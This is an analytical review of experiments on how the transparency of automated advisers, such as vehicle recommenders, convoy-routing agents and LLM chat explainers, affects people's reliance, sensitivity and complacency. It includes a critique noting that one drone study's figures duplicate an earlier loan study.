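Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and their colleagues at the University of Western Australia have studied that harder case in a series of experiments. Participants choose which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle may be a drone, a ground vehicle or a boat, and is described by three numbers for its travel time, how easily others could discover it, and the fuel it would use. Lower is better for all three. The mission sets how much each number counts. A split of 80%, 10% and 10% makes the choice easy because one number dominates, while with 45%, 45% and 10% the participant has to weigh two.

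Conditions along the route can change the numbers. A map shows four symbols for factors such as rain, each marked with the number it affects and the direction and size of the effect. Between one and three of them lie on a vehicle's route, and the participant can ignore the rest.

An automated adviser called the Recommender labels its preferred vehicle Plan A and the other Plan B. The low-transparency display uses row height in a table to show how heavily the Recommender weighted each number. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each number, and adds three bar graphs of its calculations. Symbols above each bar show any conditions the Recommender factored in, with the amount each added or subtracted. The adjusted score appears in the bar, and a green border marks the better vehicle. The low-transparency display roughly matches level 1 of the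 SAT model, and the high-transparency display adds levels 2 and 3 together.

In an invented example of a mistake a user could catch, travel time counts for 80% of the decision. The drone's time is 20 and the boat's is 23, but a storm on the drone's route adds 6, so the Recommender should choose the boat. Instead, it misses the storm and recommends the drone. On the high-transparency display, the drone's bar shows 20, with a green border and no storm symbol above it. An attentive user sees the storm on the map, notices that the symbol is missing from the graph, adds the 6 and picks the boat. If the Recommender includes the storm but gets its size wrong, the symbol appears with perhaps a 2 above it, and the user has to compare that figure with the one on the map.

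With low transparency, the same user can still reach the right answer because the map and the original scores are on the screen. But the user has to do the whole comparison from scratch and can't see where the Recommender made its error.

The researchers also had the Recommender make a mistake in 10% of the missions in which its advice was right, but the mistake was too small to change which vehicle was better. Users therefore could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error, and had to work out whether the error mattered.

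### The 2024 experiment

*Transparency Improves the Accuracy of Automation Use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports the fullest published results from a single experiment of this kind. Its 131 undergraduate participants, aged 20 on average, earned course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. After training and 20 practice missions without advice, each completed 100 missions with low transparency and 100 with high, in an order that varied between people. They had at most 25 seconds per mission, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. The researchers warned participants that it was "only reasonably reliable", and after every mission the screen showed whether the Recommender and the participant had been right.

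About half the participants (67) also saw a label showing the Recommender's confidence. The labels made no overall difference, so most of the averages below combine the two groups.

| Average | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, without confidence labels | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Hit rate, with confidence labels | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
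| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.52 | 4.24 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in the correct rejection rate. (One table in the paper prints the hit rates for low and high transparency the wrong way round. The figures here come from a more detailed table, which agrees with the text.)

In 100 missions, high transparency led the average participant to accept about four more of the 75 right recommendations, without taking more time or effort. The participant accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones with either display. This is odd, because the high-transparency display showed the Recommender's mistakes on the screen.

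Some operators may value the gain in speed more than the gain in accuracy, but workload fell by only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Trust rose even though the Recommender was equally reliable with both displays. Trust still stayed below the midpoint of its scale throughout, yet participants accepted more than a quarter of the Recommender's wrong advice.

Participants had advice in every condition of the test missions, so the experiment can't properly isolate the Recommender's effect. The practice missions, which participants did without advice, allow a rough comparison. In practice, they chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time and took about 14 seconds. The rates in the table imply that with advice they were right about 82% of the time at low transparency and about 86% at high transparency. By this comparison, the low-transparency Recommender made people faster but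 no more accurate. If anything, the comparison probably overstates the Recommender's benefit, because people had barely started to learn the task when they practised alone.

### Measuring sensitivity and bias

When the hit rate and the correct rejection rate change by different amounts, it can be hard to tell whether people have become better at judging the advice or just more likely to accept it. Human-factors researchers separate the two with measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias (c) is how far the person leans towards accepting or rejecting advice in general.

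Let H be the hit rate and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the person tends to agree with the advice. The function has no finite value at 0 or 1, so Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft adjusted perfect scores slightly. For example, a participant who rejected all 25 wrong recommendations in a block was given an F of 0.02 instead of 0.

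Suppose that operators accept 40% of wrong advice regardless of the display, and that a new explanation raises their hit rate from 0.85 to 0.92.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.29 | 1.66 |
| Bias, c | −0.39 | −0.58 |

Sensitivity and the bias towards agreement have both increased, but only because the hit rate is higher. The operators catch the same number of errors as before. Reporting that the display "improved sensitivity" could therefore mislead a reader who cares mainly about errors, and reporting that it "increased bias" could wrongly suggest that operators were accepting more bad advice.

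The value of c lies in showing what else could have happened. If sensitivity had risen to 1.66 while bias stayed at −0.39, the hit rate would have been 0.89 and operators would have rejected 67% of the wrong advice instead of 60%. In the example, they used all of their better judgement to accept more right advice and none of it to catch more errors. If they had merely become more agreeable, with sensitivity stuck at 1.29, a hit rate of 0.92 would have come with accepting 55% of the wrong advice. (These figures assume that a person's impressions of right and wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width, which is the usual assumption behind the formulas.)

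The students' results were similar to the invented ones. In the 2024 experiment, average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 with high transparency, and average c moved from −0.25 to −0.39. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice. Their own data don't show that happening, but they don't show transparency helping people reject incorrect advice either. The correct rejection rate was 0.72 with one display and 0.73 with the other.

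### Confidence labels and reminders to check

One obvious remedy is to tell people when to check a recommendation more carefully. In the 2024 experiment, the labels read "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the researchers explained that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

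Participants clearly used the labels:

| Average | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Time to a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

But they were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong when the Recommender's confidence was lower (d′ was 1.87, against 1.80 when confidence was high). They were only more reluctant to agree. They accepted about a quarter of the wrong advice labelled with lower confidence and more than a third of the wrong advice labelled with high confidence. Over 100 missions, that comes to about seven accepted errors, the same as without labels.

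The researchers had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would prompt people to check the graphs when an error was most likely. They found no sign of this, and the labels had much the same effect with either display.

Confidence information has worked elsewhere. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), described by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, it made pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft less prone to follow wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. They commonly did, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right. A vehicle operator who always rejected advice with a 60% chance of being right would do worse than one who always accepted it. A confidence label on such advice can help only if it leads the operator to check the advice better, and the students'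 checks took longer without getting better.

A later experiment, reported in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), tried a more direct prompt. Whenever their trust in the Recommender was inappropriate, some participants were told to take their time and check the display carefully. Higher transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability, but the feedback did not improve accuracy, either alone or combined with transparency. Perhaps the students were already checking the display but did not know what to look for. The AAR/AI method, which did help people find an AI's faults, gave them more specific guidance, with particular questions and an order to work in.

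### Letting people choose the explanation

People might read an explanation more thoroughly if they have asked for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Each participant completed 50 missions with low transparency, 50 with high transparency and 50 in which they could choose the level.

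In the first experiment, 73 undergraduates previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty before they chose. They asked for high transparency in only 39% of missions, although it took no extra time and did not clutter the screen. Twelve people never asked for it and four always did. They tended to choose it for missions they had rated harder (5.5 out of 10 on average, against 3.9 for the others). The researchers had marked half the missions as high-risk and told participants that mistakes in those would cost them more of their bonus. Participants chose high transparency in 40% of the high-risk missions and 37% of the low-risk ones, which was not a significant difference.

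That last result was a surprise. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), raising the stakes in the same way in a similar task led participants to check the advice more and reject more of the incorrect advice.

Letting people choose the transparency level did not improve accuracy. The hit rate was 0.88 with low transparency, 0.92 with high and 0.91 when people could choose, and the correct rejection rate did not differ significantly between the three. Participants reported a higher workload in the missions where they had to choose. The second experiment, with 88 other undergraduates, removed the preview and the stakes, and let people switch to high transparency at any point during a mission. They switched in 43% of missions, and again were no more accurate overall than with a fixed display.

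Tatasciore and colleagues do not conclude that people asked for explanations too rarely. People chose high transparency for the harder missions, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would confuse the effect of the explanation with that of the difficulty. Skipping the explanation in easy cases may be a good policy for an operator with a long queue, although it didn't lead to better decisions here.

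Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve sensitivity in either experiment, although the same research group had found such an improvement several times before. Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of their experiments. In the pooled data, high transparency raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload, and increased trust, perceived usability and the bias towards agreement. It did not raise the correct rejection rate. The pooled result is more dependable than that of any single experiment, but all six came from the same research group and used almost the same task, so it is weak evidence of how other displays would perform.

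### An experiment in which transparency did harm

Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), including Loft, had earlier tested how transparency affected people managing several uncrewed vehicles. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that higher transparency in that study increased automation bias, lowered the correct rejection rate and reduced sensitivity.

The drop in sensitivity (d′) is the most worrying of these results. If the participants had only become more willing to agree, they would have accepted more right advice along with more wrong advice, and d′ would have stayed about the same. A lower d′ means that they became worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though they had more information. The pooled analysis doesn't weaken this finding, because it evidently didn't include the 2021 experiment. Sensitivity fell in that experiment but rose in all four of the earlier experiments in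 the pool.

Transparency raised the correct rejection rate in Mercado and colleagues' study, lowered it in Bhaskara and colleagues' work and did not change it in the 2024 experiment. One likely reason for the difference is how often people expected the adviser to be wrong. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) varied this expectation in the vehicle task by telling participants before each block how reliable the Recommender was. High transparency helped people reject wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability blocks, where the researchers suspected that people had not looked at the graphs closely enough. This fits Mercado and colleagues' result, since their software's top recommendation was wrong in 37.5% of missions, compared with 25% in the 2024 experiment and 20% in the experiments on choice.

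The content of the display probably matters too. Mercado and colleagues found the largest gain in correct rejections, from 67% to 81%, when the display included notes on the uncertainties behind the software's recommendation. Unlike a label such as "somewhat confident", a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed shows the operator where to check for a mistake. However, Mercado and colleagues always showed these notes together with the software's reasoning, so their experiment didn't test the notes alone.

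Neither factor easily explains why transparency would make people worse at judging advice. The researchers' guess is that people don't always process the extra information well enough to verify the advice, and I don't have a better one.

Showing people a finished comparison may also stop them from making their own. They have to weigh up the vehicles themselves if they see only a recommended plan, but they can glance over three graphs and agree. Records of where people look would help to settle this, and Tatasciore and colleagues recommend eye-tracking or displays that users have to uncover piece by piece.

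### From students to trained operators

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had learned the task that day. Of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed, 12 tested non-experts, typically students or local volunteers. Four tested people with relevant experience: one used nuclear control room operators, one used airline pilots and two used car drivers. More than half of the 17 had a military setting, but none of the four with experienced participants tested operators of military vehicles.

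Trained operators may benefit more than students. In the second experiment on choice, high transparency made no difference to sensitivity among people who used it in their first block of missions, but it did among those who used it in their last. Using the displays seems to take practice, and the students were still improving when the experiment ended. Experience may also make people warier of bad advice. The West Point cadets, who saw no explanations, followed wrong advice less often than members of the public did.

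However, the students had an easier job than a real operator. They had one task, two options and all the relevant information on one screen, and they found out after every mission whether the advice had been right. An operator in the field may have to watch several vehicles at once and may never learn whether the rejected plan would have been better. In earlier experiments by the same group, transparency did not make up for the harm done by a second task or severe time pressure.

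Soldiers may share the students' readiness to agree when they see more, as the Israeli targeting experiment suggested.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that studies with experts in other fields have generally found that transparency improves performance. One example they give is *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in which 34 ship's navigators interpreted information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They also cite it as a reason for caution about using transparency when decisions are urgent.

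The study of nuclear operators is the most instructive because it found both a benefit and a drawback. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) ran three experiments with licensed operators in a simulated control room. When the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster to faults and found the work less complex. In the third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant through a cold start, and extra screens showed the agent's past and current activities. The screens brought no clear benefit, and operators with access to them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its readings less often.

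## Convoy routing: when more explanation reduces scrutiny

An explanation can lead people to check a machine less, as the extra screens may have done for the nuclear operators. Researchers call it complacency when people stop checking a machine closely enough to catch its mistakes, typically because they are busy and the machine is usually right. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments, run for the US Army Research Laboratory, that tested whether explanations prevent complacency and whether adding more to an explanation can bring it back.

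### Supervising the convoy

Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own crewed vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone) on a planned route through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards such as roadside bombs, snipers and fog. When the convoy approached one, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a different route, which the participant accepted or rejected.

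Each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes, with six recommendations in each, two of them wrong. A commander sent text messages reporting whether a hazard was real or had cleared, which gave every participant enough information to catch all six mistakes without any explanation from RoboLeader. If the fog had lifted, for example, the planned route was safe and the detour was unnecessary.

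Participants also watched camera feeds for armed people, clicked on any they saw, and answered 18 questions per mission from the commander. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, and some were meant for other units. But the simulation paused once a participant had acknowledged a recommendation, so checking it did not delay the convoy or let a threat go unnoticed, as it could on a real road.

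Each experiment had 60 participants, aged 21 on average, recruited through a University of Central Florida system open to students and local residents. They trained for about an hour and a half and had to score 90% on a test before they could start. Another 16 people began the first experiment but did not finish it, mostly because of equipment faults, but in three cases because they fell asleep.

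### What the messages added

The researchers randomly assigned 20 people in each experiment to each of three kinds of message. Wright and colleagues give these examples:

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | A notice recommending a new route | The same |
| Reason | "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" | "Potential IED (H), Potential Sniper (M), Dense Fog (L)" |
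| Reason and timestamp | The same reason, with "TOR: 1 [hr]" | The same three hazards, with times of 1, 2 and 4 hours |

IED stands for improvised explosive device. The letters H, M and L (high, medium and low) show how much weight RoboLeader gave each hazard. The number beside TOR ("time of report") shows how many hours ago RoboLeader received the information.

The third message added only a timestamp, which Wright and colleagues hoped would prompt people to question the quality of the information. They told participants what the number meant, but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of fog is a reason to doubt that the fog is still there, but a six-hour-old report of a bomb is harder to interpret. A one-hour-old report might reassure people that RoboLeader is up to date. The researchers also describe the timestamp inconsistently: they write that it conveyed no uncertainty, but elsewhere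 refer to "uncertainty information".

### Experiment 1: little information about the routes

In the first experiment, the map showed one hazard on the planned route and nothing about the alternative.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | Reason | Reason and timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
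| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Decision time when RoboLeader was wrong | 7.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

(The errors and correct decisions do not add up to exactly 18 because the published tables differ slightly.)

People accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations when given no reason, but fewer than a fifth when given one (p = 0.001). The reason did not lead them to reject significantly more of the right recommendations. Adding the timestamp raised the share of wrong recommendations accepted to 44% (p = 0.016). Decision times did not differ significantly.

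Adding a reason improved performance much more here than anything in the Recommender experiments. The correct rejection rate rose from 46% to 81%, but barely moved in the 2024 vehicle experiment. This is surprising because the reason only repeated what the map icon already showed. It probably helped by telling people what to check. Someone who reads that RoboLeader recommended a route to avoid fog can look for the commander's latest message about fog. As in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the explanation was accurate even when the recommendation was wrong.

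The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least, although only the difference from the timestamp group was significant. That group also rated RoboLeader's usability lowest. Wright and colleagues suggest that seeing a reason made people more critical of the recommendations. A developer who chose among the three designs based on users' preferences would have rejected the best one.

The averages don't show how widely performance varied within the timestamp group. Six of its 20 members made all 18 decisions correctly, accounting for half of the perfect scores in the experiment. Two others accepted every wrong recommendation. These differences seem to reflect different interpretations of the timestamp more than a general increase in complacency. Some participants may have worked out that the commander's message was newer than RoboLeader's report.

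### Experiment 2: hazards on both routes

In the second experiment, 60 new participants saw hazards on both routes, typically one on the planned route and two on the alternative. RoboLeader's explanations covered every hazard.

| Average per participant | Recommendation only | Reason | Reason and timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
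| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Decision time when RoboLeader was wrong | 11.1 seconds | 11.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Wright and colleagues conclude that access to an agent's reasoning has little effect on complacency when operators already have full information about their surroundings.

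One explanation is that people had little room to improve at catching wrong recommendations, since those who saw no reasons accepted only one in six. But they also rejected nearly a third of the right recommendations, and the reasons did not help with those either. The longer explanation may have been less useful because it listed three weighted hazards instead of pointing to one fact to check. The experiment was also small. The researchers estimated that groups of 20 gave them a good chance of detecting only a medium-to-large effect.

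The researchers also conclude that the timestamp again encouraged complacency, "as indicated by reduced performance and shorter" decision times. Their figures do little to support this. The timestamp group accepted more wrong recommendations than the other groups, but the increase could easily be due to chance. It also made slightly more correct decisions than the other groups and took the longest to decide when RoboLeader was wrong.

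### Did the extra route information reduce complacency?

People who saw no reasons accepted 3.25 wrong recommendations in the first experiment and only 1.00 in the second. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency even without an explanation. But people in the second experiment also rejected over four times as many right recommendations. The group averages imply these rough figures for all 18 recommendations:

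| | Recommendation only | Reason | Reason and timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share accepted | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: share accepted | 51% | 51% | 58% |
| Experiment 1: sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Experiment 2: sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

RoboLeader's recommendations were right 67% of the time. Participants who were given no reasons accepted too many recommendations in the first experiment and too few in the second, but they were about equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in both. The extra information seems to have made them more reluctant to agree without improving their judgement. Giving participants a reason in the first experiment did improve their judgement, and they accepted recommendations about as often as RoboLeader was right.

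Wright and colleagues recognise the problem and cite research showing that people who learn more about an option find more grounds for rejecting it. In the second experiment, participants knew of two hazards on RoboLeader's route and one on their own, so rejection would have looked attractive even to someone who paid little attention. They add that the explanations in the second experiment also contained weights, so the two experiments differed in more than the map. The contrast between the experiments is therefore weak evidence about how much an operator should know. Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the groups being compared.

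### Other explanations for the errors

Participants in the first experiment may not have been complacent when they accepted wrong recommendations. The researchers had told them that RoboLeader's route was at least as safe as the planned one, so accepting a wrong recommendation meant taking a needless detour, with no apparent danger. Someone who had checked carefully but was still unsure whether a hazard had cleared could sensibly accept. If the timestamp made people less sure, it would have increased acceptance for the same reason. On a real mission, a detour could waste fuel or time, and the operator might have no assurance that the recommended route was as safe.

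Wright and colleagues tried to separate complacency from honest mistakes by looking at decision times, on the theory that a complacent person decides quickly, but this did not work well. In the first experiment, the group with the fewest wrong acceptances also made them the fastest, in 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups. In the second, one table shows almost the same times for the timestamp group's wrong acceptances and correct rejections (12.4 and 12.5 seconds), which the researchers take as a possible sign of complacency. Another table in the same publication gives 15.7 and 12.9 seconds, which makes the wrong acceptances look slow and laboured. The tables probably treat extreme values differently, and the evidence for complacency is weak because it depends on which table is used.

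Overload is another possible explanation, and Wright and colleagues sometimes write as if the timestamp had overwhelmed people. In the first experiment, it added only one number to the message. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment, and the timestamp group's were the lowest in both. In the first experiment, this group also reported less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only a reason, and scored better on questions about what the convoy had passed. The researchers suspect that these people neglected the routing decisions to watch their surroundings. They may have, but they spotted no more threats than anyone else.

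The evidence for overload is stronger in the second experiment, where the timestamp group read three numbers along with three hazards and their weights. That group spotted about 40 threats on average, compared with 48 in the group that saw only reasons, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). People with less working memory also accepted more wrong recommendations, though working memory accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

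Differences between the groups could also have hidden a benefit from the reasons in the second experiment. Everyone completed a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency. By chance, 15 of the 20 people in the reason group scored high, compared with eight in the recommendation-only group and nine in the timestamp group. High scorers caught fewer of RoboLeader's mistakes when they saw its reasoning, so the reason group started at a disadvantage. But the questionnaire may not have measured complacency. High scorers also rejected more of the right recommendations and trusted RoboLeader less, the opposite of what one would expect from complacent people. Scores did not predict how many mistakes people caught in the first experiment, and with so many traits and outcomes to compare, a few links would appear by chance.

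The best-supported finding is that a short reason helped people catch mistakes when they knew little about the routes. The evidence that the timestamp did harm in the first experiment is also fairly convincing, but the cause of that harm is uncertain. Wright and colleagues tested only one addition to the reason, so they could not separate the effect of more information from that of unclear information. They could have settled this by showing a fourth group an addition of the same length with an obvious use, such as the time of the commander's last message about the hazard.

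### Mixed results on how much to display

Other early studies do not settle how much information to show either. Bhaskara reviewed five of them for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in 2017, including some of the RoboLeader work. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved people's decisions. Further information sometimes made those decisions worse, but Wright was the lead author of both papers she cites for this, so they are not independent confirmation.

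The studies' findings differed most on the effect of displaying uncertainty. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display included it. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when the display showed the agent's reasoning, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Stowers and colleagues found that adding uncertainty lowered perceived usability, which had risen in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Bhaskara concludes that the research had not shown how much or what kind of information to display.

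She suggests that too much information may overwhelm operators, yet the studies she reviewed generally found no effect on workload or response time. The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Mercado and colleagues' fullest display and RoboLeader's longest message were each the highest transparency level in their experiments, but the RoboLeader message added only a number, with no instructions.

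Sometimes an explanation does add work. Chan's (2017) master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, describes a 2014 experiment by Helldin on classifying targets. Participants worked without automated help, with a proposed classification, or with a proposal and the reasoning behind it. Greater transparency improved their performance but increased their workload and slowed their decisions. The display with reasoning contained far more information than the others, and participants thought more training would have made them faster and more accurate. An explanation can still help when people are busy. Chan also cites an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which information about the context of an agent's decision improved performance only when the task was demanding.

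## Drone intrusion alerts: a dashboard compared with a chat assistant

The designers of the convoy and vehicle displays decided in advance what operators would see. A chat assistant gives operators more choice by letting them ask questions and get answers in plain language. The August 2026 drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues compared such an assistant with a conventional dashboard. They concluded that people found the assistant more useful but were more likely to abandon a correct judgement after using it. That may well be right, but most of the paper's behavioural figures are identical to those in an earlier study of loan decisions, and the loan study is the better evidence.

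### One set of explanations, two interfaces

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on records that combined drones' network traffic with their physical movements. It correctly classified 81% of the records held back for testing. Four tools explained its classifications: SHAP, counterfactuals, plots of how the probability of an attack changes with one input, and a what-if tool. The dashboard gave each tool its own module, which users opened from a menu. The chat assistant ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and called the same four tools.

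Suppose an operator sees an alert for a denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a system with traffic, and types "Why did this alert fire?" The language model first matches the question to one of the four kinds of explanation, in this case SHAP. It then sends a structured request to the SHAP program, which calculates how much each input contributed to the alert's score. Finally, the model explains those numbers in a paragraph, for example by saying that an unusual rate of packets raised the score most. If the operator asks what would have to be different for the alert to be harmless, the model follows the same three steps using the counterfactual program. That program returns the old and new values of a few inputs, or a message that it found no valid counterfactual.

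A dashboard user reads the plots and numbers directly. A chat assistant saves the user from finding the right module, but it can misinterpret the question or misdescribe the result. The researchers checked the SHAP values but not the paragraphs the assistant wrote about those values.

### What the experiment measured

The 57 participants knew something about AI but were not serving military operators. They were split into three groups of 19: one saw the verdict alone, one used the dashboard and one used the assistant. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, which the researchers chose so that the detector was right on 14. The set included some high-confidence mistakes and some low-confidence correct verdicts, so participants could not simply trust the detector whenever it was confident.

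Participants gave one judgement before using the interface and another afterwards, so the researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that participants corrected after right advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of right first judgements that they kept despite wrong advice.

For example, a participant might at first misjudge 6 of the 14 alerts on which the detector is right, then correct 3 of them, for a relative AI reliance of 0.50. If the same person at first correctly judges 4 of the 6 alerts on which the detector is wrong, but keeps only 1 of those judgements, relative self-reliance is 0.25.

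The paper reports these averages:

| Average | Verdict alone | Dashboard | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgements that agreed with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Someone who always accepted the detector's verdict would have scored 0.70. By these figures, the dashboard group beat that score by less than one alert in 20, and the assistant group by about one in 100. People who saw only the verdict would have scored higher by always accepting it.

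People who used the chat assistant rated its explanations slightly more useful than dashboard users rated the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90). They also rated their understanding of the detector slightly higher (3.78 against 3.68).

With 19 people per group, the study is too small to establish that the chat assistant was worse than the dashboard, even if the results are taken at face value. The gap in self-reliance between them is 0.18, but the scores vary so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.43. The gap of 0.46 between the chat assistant and the verdict alone is large enough to detect with groups this small. The paper tests only whether the three groups differ overall and does not compare the two interfaces directly.

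### The match with an earlier loan study

A more serious problem is that many of the drone paper's figures match those of an earlier study on a different task. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with chat assistants, using 306 people who judged loan applications. The two papers' results tables have five measures in common. For the three conditions that the studies share, 13 of the 15 averages are identical to two decimal places, as are all 15 standard deviations. All five values of H, the statistic that tests whether groups differ, are also identical.

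The drone paper and the loan study report the same averages except for accuracy with the dashboard and the chat assistant. Accuracy was 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat assistant in the drone paper, but 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan study. The difference matters because always following the AI would have scored 0.70, and the drone groups were above that while the loan groups were below it.

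Two experiments with different people, tasks and numbers of cases would not produce such a match by chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study or explain the overlap, and the papers alone do not show how it came about.

The values of H also fit the loan study's sample better. Nguyen and colleagues do not state whether they tested one score per participant or treated every judgement as a separate observation, which would exaggerate the evidence because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If they used one score per participant, the published averages and standard deviations for self-reliance imply an H of roughly 10 for 57 people, but the reported value is 38.26. The same rough calculation for the loan study's five groups gives about 38. Of the drone paper's other four H values, all except the one for accuracy are also much too large for its sample.

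The drone paper's reliance and accuracy figures should not count as evidence about drone operators until the researchers explain the overlap. Its nearly equal trust ratings for the two interfaces can't be compared with those reliance figures either.

### Chat and dashboard explanations in loan decisions

He and colleagues recruited participants online, and most had no background in machine learning. Each person judged whether ten applicants were creditworthy using eleven facts about each, such as income and credit history, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the ten. Separate groups saw no explanation, a dashboard or one of three chat assistants. The simplest assistant offered fixed questions on buttons. A second version also prompted people to compare the AI's reasons with their own. The third used GPT-4 and let people type anything.

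Because every answer was a simple yes or no, the published averages also reveal roughly how much right and wrong advice each group accepted:

| Average | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
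| Time for the whole study | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 52 minutes | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). The GPT-4 group accepted a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. One possible reason is that the AI made two of its three mistakes with confidence, and those two may have involved applicants whose records would mislead a person too.

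Haste doesn't seem to explain the result, since the GPT-4 group took the longest. Its members were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the inputs that mattered most to the model. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their data fit that idea, since participants who reported better understanding were more likely to agree with the AI and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

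The difference in self-reliance between the dashboard and GPT-4 chat groups was statistically significant, with about 61 people in each group. But the researchers recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up, so they did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. Each person's self-reliance score was also based on at most three loans. The study is good evidence that fluent answers can fail to improve lay people's judgement. It is weaker evidence that chat is worse than a dashboard, and it provides little evidence about trained analysts. The button chat had the highest average accuracy, so a conversational format may not be harmful in itself.

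The loan study is also better evidence for distinguishing trust from reliance. GPT-4 users reported, if anything, slightly less trust than dashboard users, but they abandoned more of their correct answers.

### Feature explanations and wrong advice about car prices

The loan experiment gave people several kinds of explanation at once, while *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested feature attributions alone. In this experiment, 200 people recruited online judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer. For 102 of them, the answer came with a SHAP explanation. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

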